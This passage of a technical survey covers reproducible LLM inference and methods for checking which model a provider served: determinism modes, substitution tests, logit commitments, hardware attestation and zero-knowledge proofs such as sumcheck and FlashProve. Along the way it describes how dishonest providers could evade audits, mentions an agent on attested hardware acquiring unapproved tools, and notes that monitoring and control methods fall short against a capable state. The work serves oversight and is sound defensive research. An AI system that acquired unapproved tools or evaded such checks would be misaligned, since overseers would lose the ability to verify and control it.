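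A server's deterministic mode may also not cover everything the server does. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split a long prompt, and its use of the cache. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the same mode with the same attention kernel matched in only 193 of the 296 tests that varied the batch, and in none of the 90 that varied how the prompt was split. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed some tests of every kind on Gemma. Many of these mismatches would not change a token, but an auditor who needs exact repetition has to test the mode on the model being audited.

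Qin and colleagues then built a serving program, also called Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that batching, splitting prompts and caching cannot change the logits. The proof covers a fixed model on fixed hardware and software, and assumes the compiler translates the kernels correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

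### Generating quickly and checking afterwards

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues introduced in January 2026, keeps the fast kernels unchanged and corrects their occasional differences. Suppose M has begun an answer with "Feynman", and the fast kernels generate "was", "born" and "near" as candidates for the next three tokens. LLM-42 then runs the model again on all four tokens at once to find what it would generate after each one. This second run always has the same shape, so it adds numbers in the same order.

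If the second run also gives "was" and "born" but has "in" where the fast run had "near", LLM-42 keeps the first two tokens, replaces the third with "in" and continues from there. If all three tokens match, it keeps them and adds a fourth from the second run. It also replaces the fast run's cached results, because small differences in the cache could change a later token. The user sees only tokens that have passed the check. The second run gives the same result every time, but it isn't more accurate than the first.

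In practice, LLM-42 checks more tokens at a time. It had to recompute about 7% of the tokens with 32 tokens per check and about 46% with 256, because one mismatch forces it to discard every token after it. It therefore keeps the checks short and makes them more efficient by checking several requests together. Only customers who ask for a repeatable answer need the check, and in the test with 11 requests the server maintained 911 tokens per second. But the prototype briefly pauses all requests during a check, and it can't reuse cached text from earlier requests.

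The method is less attractive if every request has to be repeatable, as when an auditor re-runs M's whole test. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their bulk workloads, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels in an experiment with many simultaneous requests. They also found that LLM-42 rejected 18% of the fast tokens on Qwen3-8B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second model is not dense, so a rounding difference may change which weights it uses. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the work by rechecking a token only when the leading logits are close together, but the threshold must be wide enough to catch every possible flip.

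Another approach is to keep the shape of the batch constant. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then always generates text in a batch of 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. On three large models, Zhao and colleagues found that CoRun generated 15–324% more text per second than batch-invariant kernels. The dummy tokens waste a lot of computation when there are few requests, so CoRun suits large test runs better than live chat. BlockLock pads prompts to standard lengths and keeps the protected request in the same place in a batch of fixed size. Its main version added less than 1% to the response time of ordinary batching in PyTorch.

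### Replacing fractions with whole numbers

All of these methods control the order of addition. Exact integer arithmetic instead makes the order irrelevant, because whole numbers give the same total in any order as long as the total isn't too large for the computer to store. For example, M's trace includes the line 0.0132 × −1.87. If the program stores both numbers in ten-thousandths, they become 132 and −18,700, and every computer gets exactly −2,468,400 as their product. The program keeps track of the scale separately.

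*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes software that runs whole models this way. The software converts the weights to whole numbers once, in advance. It looks up functions such as exponentials in a prepared table, because processors' own versions of these functions can round differently. Karim's company, Pelloran, sells a system built on the software.

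Karim ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor, and the hashes of the logits were identical. He then divided GLM-4.5-Air, which has 107 billion weights, among three machines, none of which had enough memory for the whole converted model. Their answer to the prompt was "The capital of France is Paris," and the result matched a single-machine run at each of the model's 46 layers. Producing those seven tokens took more than ten minutes, including setup and reading the prompt.

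Karim doesn't claim any speedup over ordinary arithmetic. The conversion also changes the model slightly. On a test text of 512 tokens, the integer version of Qwen2.5-0.5B had the same most likely next token as the original at 509 positions, and the other three were near-ties. An auditor therefore can't use an integer version to reproduce an answer that M gave in floating point, so the developer would have to serve the integer version from the start.

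The output of Karim's software still depends on the batch, for a different reason. The software scales each group of numbers by the largest one, so another request with a larger number can change the rounding for the whole group. Karim points to N. Barry's project detllm, which chooses its scales in a way that avoids this. It ran Qwen3-0.6B with identical results on two generations of NVIDIA graphics processors and on processors from AMD, Intel and Apple. So far, identical results across both different hardware and different traffic have been shown only on a very small model.

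### What each method guarantees

| Method | What can change without affecting the answer | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Other requests and the size of the batch | Type of hardware, software version, number of processors sharing the model |
| LLM-42 | Other requests and the size of the batch | The same, plus the number of tokens per check |
| CoRun | Other requests, up to a fixed maximum | The same as for batch-invariant kernels, plus the padded batch size |
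| BlockLock | Contents and lengths of the other requests | The whole tested setup, including the batch size |
| Karim's integer software | Type of processor and number of machines | Batches and the way the server schedules the work |
| Barry's detllm | Other requests and the types of processor tested | The converted weights and the program |

An auditor who uses one of the floating-point methods needs the same type of processor and the same software as the developer, but not the developer's own machine. None of these methods guarantees that an H100 will reproduce the exact bits from an older A100. Zhao and colleagues mention kernels that always add in the same tree-like pattern, so the number of processors sharing a model can also change without changing the output.

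The method also has to be in use when the model gives the original answer. If M refused the chemistry question in March on an ordinary server, turning on a deterministic mode in June will make the June answers match each other, but it won't necessarily reproduce the March refusal, which may have depended on a batch that nobody recorded.

### What customers of a commercial service can get

Customers who use a model over the internet generally can't choose or see the batch size or the type of processor, and the company can change its software between two requests. According to an undated guide by the AI vendor Morph, OpenAI and Google accept a seed on a best-effort basis, Anthropic doesn't offer one, and none of the three guarantees identical output. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Atıl and colleagues that found varying output from every hosted model it tested, even with settings that should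 have prevented it.

A customer who needs exact repetition can instead run an open model on rented or owned hardware. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for NVIDIA graphics processors of compute capability 8.0 or higher (which covers those made since about 2020) and some AMD and Intel hardware. vLLM's developers have validated the batch-invariant mode on open models from several companies, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. For a model with secret weights, such as the developer's own M, only the company or an evaluator with inside access can arrange an exact re-run. Such a re-run can also help show which model a provider used.

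### Repeating a mistake exactly

Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce logits that differ from those the model should produce. A bug in the serving software will repeat on every run. Likewise, if a model has learned that Feynman was born in 1919 instead of 1918, batch-invariant kernels will make it give the wrong year 1,000 times out of 1,000.

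In one of his own tests, Karim split the model OLMoE-1B-7B among six machines in three places, including two Raspberry Pis, and the output had the same hash as on a single machine. But that version of the software used the wrong value for a small constant in normalisation, 0.000001 instead of 0.00001. OLMoE selects a few of its many sub-networks to process each token, and with the wrong constant its selections agreed with those of the original model only 45.5% of the time. After Karim corrected the constant, 508 of 512 selections agreed. The hashes had matched despite the mistake because every machine had made it.

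## Checking which model answered by re-running it or trusting the hardware

A company serving M could save money by answering with a smaller model or a compressed copy of M, and users could rarely tell from a single reply. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution. They note that it need not be fraud, since a busy provider might send some requests to whichever version has spare capacity.

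Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, often in countries those companies don't serve. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services by fingerprinting, which means sending carefully chosen questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. Eleven failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. They caution that a low score doesn't identify its cause, and that a fingerprint match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof.

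Even when a company is honest, an outside team that tested M before release may be unable to tell whether the public version is the one it tested. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) checked whether the team could tell from a code that OpenAI's older interface returns with each answer, which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that produced the answer. Over two months they collected 69,600 codes from six model names, always sending the same prompt with the same settings. Even the most stable name, a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one accounted for less than a fifth of its answers. A new code might only reflect new server software, so these results don't show that OpenAI swapped any weights, but they do mean that an auditor can't use the code to confirm that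 nothing changed.

### What the text alone can reveal

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models usually named their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or compression got a reliable answer. A provider can also write a false name into the system prompt. Compression is hard to detect from test scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could recognise published test questions and send only those to the real model.

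A better approach is to compare many answers with those from a trusted reference. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects two pools of answers to the same prompts, one from the provider and one from the reference, and counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two of the provider's answers, but a mixed pair agrees at only 15. The test adds the two within-pool averages and subtracts twice the mixed one, which gives 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. If both pools came from the same model, the result would be close to zero. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the pools many times to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

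With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration, such as compression or extra training, about three times in four. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta published. Each audit cost less than $1. The test requires only samples, so an auditor can also use it on a model with secret weights, by comparing a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, or one month's answers with the next month's.

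The test is much weaker against a provider that cheats only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed model and the rest from the real one, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. To address this, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking each of the provider's answers among many that the auditor generates from the real model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. But honest providers differ in their temperatures, system prompts and other settings, and a test that tolerates these differences may miss a partial substitution.

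*API-TAIL* (2026), published in October, addresses that problem by looking for individual answers that don't fit. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, but only text from the provider. For each token, the auditor calculates the surprisal, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. After "The dog chased", "cat" has a surprisal of 0.42 and "car" 2.32, and the average for tokens drawn from that model is 0.85. The auditor scores each answer by how far its total surprisal is above the average total, divided by the spread expected by chance. Changing the temperature shifts all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that best centres the whole batch. The auditor then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and compares the count with honest runs under 16 to 19 different configurations.

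*API-TAIL*'s false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest offerings of two open models. With 200 requests, it detected a provider replacing 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test detected none of the 10% substitutions under the same calibration. But under typical user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected the substitution when the Qwen developer's own platform supplied 10% of the answers from an older release, Qwen3.6-27B, in place of Qwen3.8-27B. It detected the same old release from another provider 69% of the time. The method also counts providers that use 8-bit weights as honest, so a customer who objects to that compression needs another test.

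A customer who only wants to know whether the model changed can find out more cheaply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, then keeps sending those prompts and compares how often each token appears. Even a slight change to the model can noticeably shift those frequencies. The method matched the accuracy of approaches that need access to token probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. It can't identify the new model or tell a swap from a harmless update.

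### Regenerating the answer from the seed

An auditor who has the weights and the seed can predict nearly every token. Karvonen and colleagues call their version of this method Token-DiFR. The auditor runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass to get the logits at every position. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again. The auditor then uses the seed to reproduce the random noise that the provider should have added to the logits.

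Suppose the logits are again 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", and the noise from the seed is 0.1, 1.0 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1, 2.0 and 0.6, so the auditor expects "cat". If the provider's answer has "cat", the score for that token is 0. If it has "ball", the score is 0.1, the gap between the totals for "cat" and "ball", which a rounding difference might explain. If it has "car", the score is 1.5, which rounding is much less likely to explain.

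Honest providers and the auditor picked the same token more than 98% of the time, but a slightly wrong setup often matches on more than 95% of tokens too. The auditor therefore averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by generating answers with the correct model on different graphics processors and with the work divided in different ways, which showed how large the average gets from rounding alone. They could then separate 4-bit compression from honest runs almost perfectly with 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the attention cache in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

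Auditors have some choice in what counts as honest noise. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used serving program produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit cache, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest set. Even without it, pooling two types of processor added enough variation to hide a temperature of 1.1 where the provider had promised 1.0. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change too.

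Knowing the seed also helps an auditor catch a provider that hides a compressed model by adjusting the temperature. A test that checks only how probable the answers are on average can miss this, because the provider can choose a temperature that makes the average look right. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this trick, the simpler test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked. Without a seed, an auditor can request answers at temperature 0, where sampling adds no noise. That would catch an honest mistake, but a dishonest provider could run the real model for requests at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for all others.

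An auditor needs far fewer tokens if the provider also shares some of the model's internal numbers. Karvonen and colleagues had the provider send a compressed record of the model's intermediate numbers, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) compared full sets of logits for three-token sequences. Rounding changed the logits by at most 10.9 in total. A single step of further training changed them by at least 471, and 8-bit compression by at least 3,499, so a threshold of 15 to 20 easily separates rounding from these changes to the model. The paper's scheme hides the three test tokens inside an encrypted prompt so that the provider can't single them out, but computing on encrypted prompts is still very slow.

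A provider could write any text it liked, run the real model over it afterwards and send a perfect record of this kind. The record would show that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model chose the words.

### Checking a model whose weights are secret

Customers can't run any of these comparisons themselves because M's developer won't give them the weights. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) have the provider do the comparison and prove that it did so correctly. They assume that rounding prevents anyone from reproducing a run exactly, so an auditor should ask how close the run was to an ideal one.

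The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of M. The commitment is a short fingerprint, such as a hash, that ties the provider to one exact set of weights without revealing them. The provider then serves customers with its usual faster arithmetic. For each answer, it records the logits behind every token and sends the customer a commitment to that record. The record takes about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, and the provider can delete it after a set time if nobody asks for an audit.

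The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals the audit only after receiving the answer and its commitment. The provider must then run the full-precision model over the same text, forcing it to follow the tokens already chosen, and calculate how much the two sets of probabilities differ at each position. One measure adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. If the full-precision model gave "cat", "ball" and "car" probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the server's logits gave 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, the distance would be half of 0.12, or 0.06. The provider returns the distances with a proof that it calculated them from the committed weights and logits. Guo and colleagues argue that a provider trying to save money gains nothing by recording false logits.

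For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at about one token in 6,000 when the server used ordinary 16-bit numbers. The rate rose to about one in 60 when the server used 8-bit numbers, and to one in nine when it ran the much smaller Llama 3 8B instead. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed the limit. With the limits that Guo and colleagues chose, the auditor caught 42–99% of answers from a smaller model, but only 1.3–10.3% of those from an 8-bit version. They put the false alarm rate below one in 100,000, but this is an extrapolation, because they had only a few thousand honest answers, none of which raised an alarm.

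Recording the logits slowed the servers by 1% or less, but producing the proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer. The method doesn't need secure graphics processors, but the prototype produced its proofs in a secure area of an ordinary processor, so the auditor still has to trust some hardware. The other option, a purely cryptographic proof, is even slower.

The method can in principle also catch inflated bills. Some providers charge for reasoning tokens that customers never see, and customers can't tell from the answer whether the count was inflated. Guo and colleagues show mathematically that adding fake tokens amounts to a form of model substitution, but they didn't test this case separately.

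### When an exact match is possible

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) argue that exact reproduction is feasible. Their system fixes the type of graphics processor, the driver and the software, and uses kernels that always add numbers in the same order. They ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, and across 10,000 runs every hash of the prompt, logits and tokens matched. The kernels ran at 95–98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library. During testing they found mismatches caused by faulty memory, which they solved by requiring error-correcting memory.

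Exact repetition removes the need to choose a threshold. The operator publishes a signed receipt with hashes of the request and the answer, and anyone entitled to see the request can run it again and compare. A difference of even one byte shows something is wrong. If somebody disputes an answer, a committee repeats the run in secure hardware and votes, and an operator that loses the vote forfeits part of its deposit. One honest checker is enough to detect a false answer, but the penalty requires that honest members hold at least two thirds of the committee's financial stake.

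Each paper's conclusion holds for the kind of system it covers. Alves and colleagues also compared A100 processors with H100s, and none of the hashes matched. A large company that spreads requests over several types of chip, changes its software every week and uses the fastest kernels available would have to give up some of that to offer exact repetition, so for now an auditor has to accept results that match within a tolerance. A company that sets aside a uniform group of machines for customers who need verifiable answers can offer exact repetition with modest overhead. An exact match also lets the auditor judge a single short answer, whereas Guo and colleagues' method fails to detect most individual answers from an 8-bit model and relies on checking many.

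### How many answers to check

Because a provider that wants to save money has to cheat often, an auditor can check a small random sample. Suppose the provider uses a substitute model for 1% of its answers and the check always detects it. The chance that 300 randomly chosen answers are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one substitute. Checking 300 answers works practically as well for a service with a billion requests a day as for one with 100,000.

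A weaker check needs a larger sample. In Guo and colleagues' example, the provider cheats on 10% of answers and the check detects only 1% of those, so each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the provider. It takes about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of doing so. If the provider cheated on 1% of answers, it would take about 30,000.

At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, an auditor making 3,000 checks a day would wrongly flag an honest provider's answer about once a month. Guo and colleagues therefore allow a provider three flagged answers a day before rejecting it. The provider that cheats on 10% of answers would exceed that limit on roughly one day in three, and would be very unlikely to go a month without exceeding it.

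Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, reverses the calculation to bound the share of bad answers when every check passes. If n checks all pass and the auditor accepts a risk α of being wrong, that share is at most 1 − α^(1/n). At a 5% risk, the bound is just under 1% after 300 checks and about 0.1% after 3,000.

These figures hold only if the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests and the sample covers all the traffic that matters. A provider that substituted a model only at night, or only for customers in one country, would pass every check made during the day or from other countries. Random sampling is also very unlikely to catch a rare, deliberate change. If an operator altered one answer in a million, such as one that decides a large insurance claim, 300 random checks would have a 0.03% chance of including an altered answer.

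### Attestation by secure hardware

An auditor can rely on a processor that reports which software it is running, instead of repeating the work. The processor has a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering what happens inside. When software starts there, the processor calculates a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs a report containing it. The signature traces back to a key held by the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value and confirms that the report is recent.

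A large model also needs graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the Intel main processor and the NVIDIA graphics processors each produce a signed report. The graphics processors release the session keys only after the reports pass inspection, and the hardware encrypts data sent between the chips. In the design that Ristea and Mavroudis discuss, the protected software also signs every answer with a key that the report ties to that software, so a customer can tell that the answer came from it.

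The measurement has to cover the weights as well as the program. Otherwise the report would show which server program started, but not which model it loaded. The outside team that tested M before release could calculate a hash of its weights and publish it. Customers could then check, without seeing the weights, that the servers answering them had loaded a file with the same hash. That would answer the evaluator's question of whether the public M is the tested one, which comparing texts cannot settle with certainty.

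The protection slows the model moderately. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 with and without it. The protected version generated 15% less text per second when it handled one request at a time, but only 3% less with 64 at once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

Phones already use this technology to protect fingerprint and face data, and cloud companies sell it as "confidential computing", according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). Using it to prove to customers which model answered is much less developed. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in May 2026 that AI services still lacked the necessary system for managing keys, and the provider has to cooperate from the start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls NVIDIA's H100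 the most relevant product for regulators, since the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but concludes that the technology needs more research before governments could rely on it.

Attestation moves the customer's trust from the provider to other people. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attestation for checking how a funding agency's AI scored applications, says the evidence is only as strong as the hardware design, the list of approved measurements and the manufacturer's signing system. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in secure processors, and the operator being checked usually has the machines in its own building. Somebody also has to read the approved software, because the hardware will sign reports for faulty programs too. Zhou adds that an agent running on attested hardware may still acquire tools that nobody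 approved.

How serious these weaknesses are depends on who might cheat. A reseller trying to save on computing costs is unlikely to break into a chip, but a government that wanted to hide what its data centres were running might have the skill to try. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI models in use, including technical checks of this kind, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the machines itself.

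## Proving with cryptography that an answer came from a given model

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that an answer came from model M without requiring customers to trust a chip manufacturer, as attestation does, or to have a copy of the weights, as re-running the answer does. The provider, called the prover, runs M and then does a lot of extra arithmetic to produce a proof file for the answer. The customer or auditor, called the verifier, checks the file on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. If the answer came from a different model, the check almost certainly fails, even if the provider knows exactly how it works.

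### Commitments and proofs

The provider first publishes a commitment to M's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. Otherwise it could answer with a cheaper model and truthfully prove that the cheaper model gave the answer. A simple way to commit to the number 42 is to append a long random string to it and publish the hash of the result. Without the random string, anyone could hash every number up to 100 and see which hash matched. To open the commitment, the provider reveals the number and the string, and anyone can check that they produce the published hash.

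A Merkle tree lets the provider prove something about one of M's weights without revealing the whole 16-gigabyte weights file, as it would have to with a single hash of the file. The provider cuts the file into small pieces, hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, is left. With about a million pieces, the provider can show that any one of them belongs under the root by revealing that piece and just 20 other hashes.

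A proof system should be complete, meaning an honest prover can always convince the verifier. It should also be sound, meaning the verifier rejects a false claim except with a tiny probability, whatever the prover does. If it is also zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

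### The sumcheck protocol

Many proof systems for AI models use sumcheck, a method in which the prover claims a total for a very long list of numbers and the verifier confirms it without adding them up. This small example uses arithmetic modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 105 becomes 4.

The formula g(x,y) = 2x + xy + 3y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, has four possible values: 0, 2, 3 and 6. The prover claims that they add up to 11.

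The prover first leaves x as a variable X, adds g(X,0) = 2X and g(X,1) = 3X + 3, and sends the sum, 5X + 3. The verifier tries X = 0 and X = 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11. This doesn't prove that 5X + 3 is the right formula, so the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. The formula gives 38 at X = 7, and the prover now has to show that g(7,0) + g(7,1) is 38.

The prover puts 7 in place of x and sends 14 + 10Y. The verifier checks that 14 + 24 = 38 and picks another random number, say 5, to put in place of Y, which gives 64. It then calculates g(7,5) from the original formula: 14 + 35 + 15 = 64. The numbers match, so it accepts the total.

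For four numbers, this takes longer than adding them up. But a formula with 30 variables has more than a billion values to add, and the verifier still needs only 30 short rounds and one final calculation.

### Catching a false total

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 12. It can't send the true formula, 5X + 3, because 3 + 8 isn't 12. It could send 6X + 3 instead, which gives 3 + 9 = 12. But two different straight lines meet at most once, and these two meet only at X = 0. When the verifier picks 7, the false formula gives 45 instead of 38.

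The prover then needs a second formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 45. It could send 14 + 17Y, whose values there are 14 and 31. When the verifier picks 5, this formula gives 99, but g(7,5) is 64, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The verifier accepts a false claim only if it happens to pick a point where the true and false lines agree. The chance is at most 1 in 101 in each round, or about 2% in total. Real systems choose from far more numbers. With 2^128 to choose from, 30 rounds, and curves that can meet at two points instead of one, the total chance is below 2 in 10^37.

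The prover can produce the whole proof alone, which avoids the inconvenience of exchanging messages with the verifier for every answer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which adapts a DeepSeek model for such proofs, does this with a standard technique called Fiat–Shamir. The prover hashes the messages it has produced so far and uses the result in place of the random number the verifier would have sent. The verifier later recalculates the hashes.

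This lets a cheating prover privately try one false message after another until one produces a hash that suits it. In the example modulo 101, that would take about 50 attempts. Designers therefore often aim for 128-bit security, meaning that cheating should take about 2^128 attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take about ten trillion years.

### Turning a layer into sums

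The formula g also stores the list 0, 2, 3, 6 as its values at the four combinations of 0 and 1. A formula can store any list of numbers this way, including M's weights.

Most of M's work consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. With inputs 3 and 5 and weights 2 and 4, for example, the output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The formula 3 + 2X represents the inputs, giving the first at X = 0 and the second at X = 1, and 2 + 2X represents the weights in the same way. Their product is 6 + 10X + 4X², which is 6 at X = 0 and 20 at X = 1, for a total of 26. If the verifier picks X = 9, the product is 420, or 16 modulo 101. To finish the check, the verifier needs the values of the two shorter formulas at 9, which are 21 for the inputs and 20 for the weights.

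The verifier can't calculate the 20 because it doesn't have the weights. The prover supplies that number and proves that it agrees with the commitment. The 20 depends on all the weights, so opening one piece of a Merkle tree isn't enough. Hash-based systems therefore first encode the weights as a longer list, so that changing one weight changes much of the list. The prover commits to the longer list, and the verifier inspects a few random entries. The prover also mixes in random numbers so that the inspected entries reveal nothing about the weights.

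The 21 depends on the layer's inputs, which came from the layer before. Another sumcheck can confirm that number, and the process continues back to the prompt, which the verifier knows. One sumcheck can cover the multiplication of two tables of numbers, because the verifier can check a random combination of all the results at once.

### Steps that are harder to prove

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication well, but a model also calculates exponentials and square roots, and some layers replace negative numbers with zero. Even telling whether a number is negative is difficult in modular arithmetic, since −3 and 98 are the same number modulo 101.

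The usual solution is a table that lists every allowed input with its output. The prover then gives a proof, called a lookup argument, that every pair it used appears in the table. For 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 rows.

Rounding needs a similar check. To divide 2,468 by 100 and round the result, the prover supplies the answer, 25, and the error, −32. The verifier checks that 25 × 100 − 32 = 2,468 and uses a table to confirm that the error is between −50 and 49. A model rounds a huge number of intermediate results, so together these small checks take a lot of work.

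Sumcheck requires exact arithmetic, which floating point doesn't provide, so engineers first convert the model to whole numbers, and the proof covers the converted model. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang consider this acceptable for checking answers but not training. Even for answers, if the provider serves customers with the floating-point version, the converted model may choose a different token when two are nearly tied, and an honest provider could not then prove its own answer.

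### How the cost has fallen

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes for one pass |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds |
| NANOZK (2026) | About the size of GPT-2 | 43 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | About 0.7 seconds per token |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
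| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 |

These times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of text, so only the large differences are meaningful. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who give the figures for the two oldest systems, say zkLLM used special lookup and attention methods that ran on graphics processors. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported a speedup of about 185 times over ZKML, largely from more efficient proofs for the multiplications and the nonlinear steps.

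*NANOZK* describes a system that proves each layer separately, so that many machines can work in parallel. Its proofs are only 6.9 kilobytes, and checking one takes 23 milliseconds. When proving every layer would take too much computation, the system can prove only the layers that matter most, but the verifier has no proof for the others.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole answers, whereas earlier systems mostly proved a single token or one part of the calculation. It takes the finished text and proves that every token in it is the right one, much as an auditor with the weights can check a finished answer in a single pass. Imitating the way a model writes one token after another would make the proof far larger. The system handled 174 tokens per minute on GPT-2 and 86 on Gemma 3, and checking took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines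 raised the speed to as many as 1,855 tokens per minute.

### FlashProve

*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic researchers built with cryptographers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a 4-bit, whole-number version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights.

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In many of its layers, a small network called a router sends each token to one of 128 sub-networks, called experts, and another expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's weights. FlashProve proves that the experts that ran did their computations correctly and that the router chose the right ones, without revealing which they were. It does not hide the model's general design.

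The provider first spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment to the weights. The commitment covers about 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The customer downloads the commitment once, which is about 6.5 megabytes, and then downloads one proof for each request.

A single H100 can produce the proofs, although it has only 80 gigabytes of memory and Maverick's weights take up 232. The weights stay in the computer's main memory, and the prover loads them one section at a time. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that each proof involves about 2,000 sumchecks. The proof's security depends on a hash function rather than on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve.

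The headline speed of about 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens in a batch of 24 requests, according to 孙 (2026) in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. Each request contained 1,024 tokens. One proof took about 58 seconds, but the batch took only about 223 seconds because the requests shared some of the work. In this main test, each proof checked only one output token, the one right after the prompt, and showed that it was the model's top choice. In another test, the proofs checked every token of the reply, which took no measurably longer. Counting only those reply tokens, the speed was about 39 per second.

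Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, more than 4,000 times the size of the text it covers at four bytes per token. The customer can check it without a graphics processor, in about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one. For the earlier VerInf system, 孙 reports a 93.6-gigabyte proof that took 17.7 hours to check, though on different hardware and with a different setup.

Producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The baseline was vLLM reading the same requests on eight H100s with 8-bit numbers. Generating a reply one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the ratio would probably be lower for requests with long replies.

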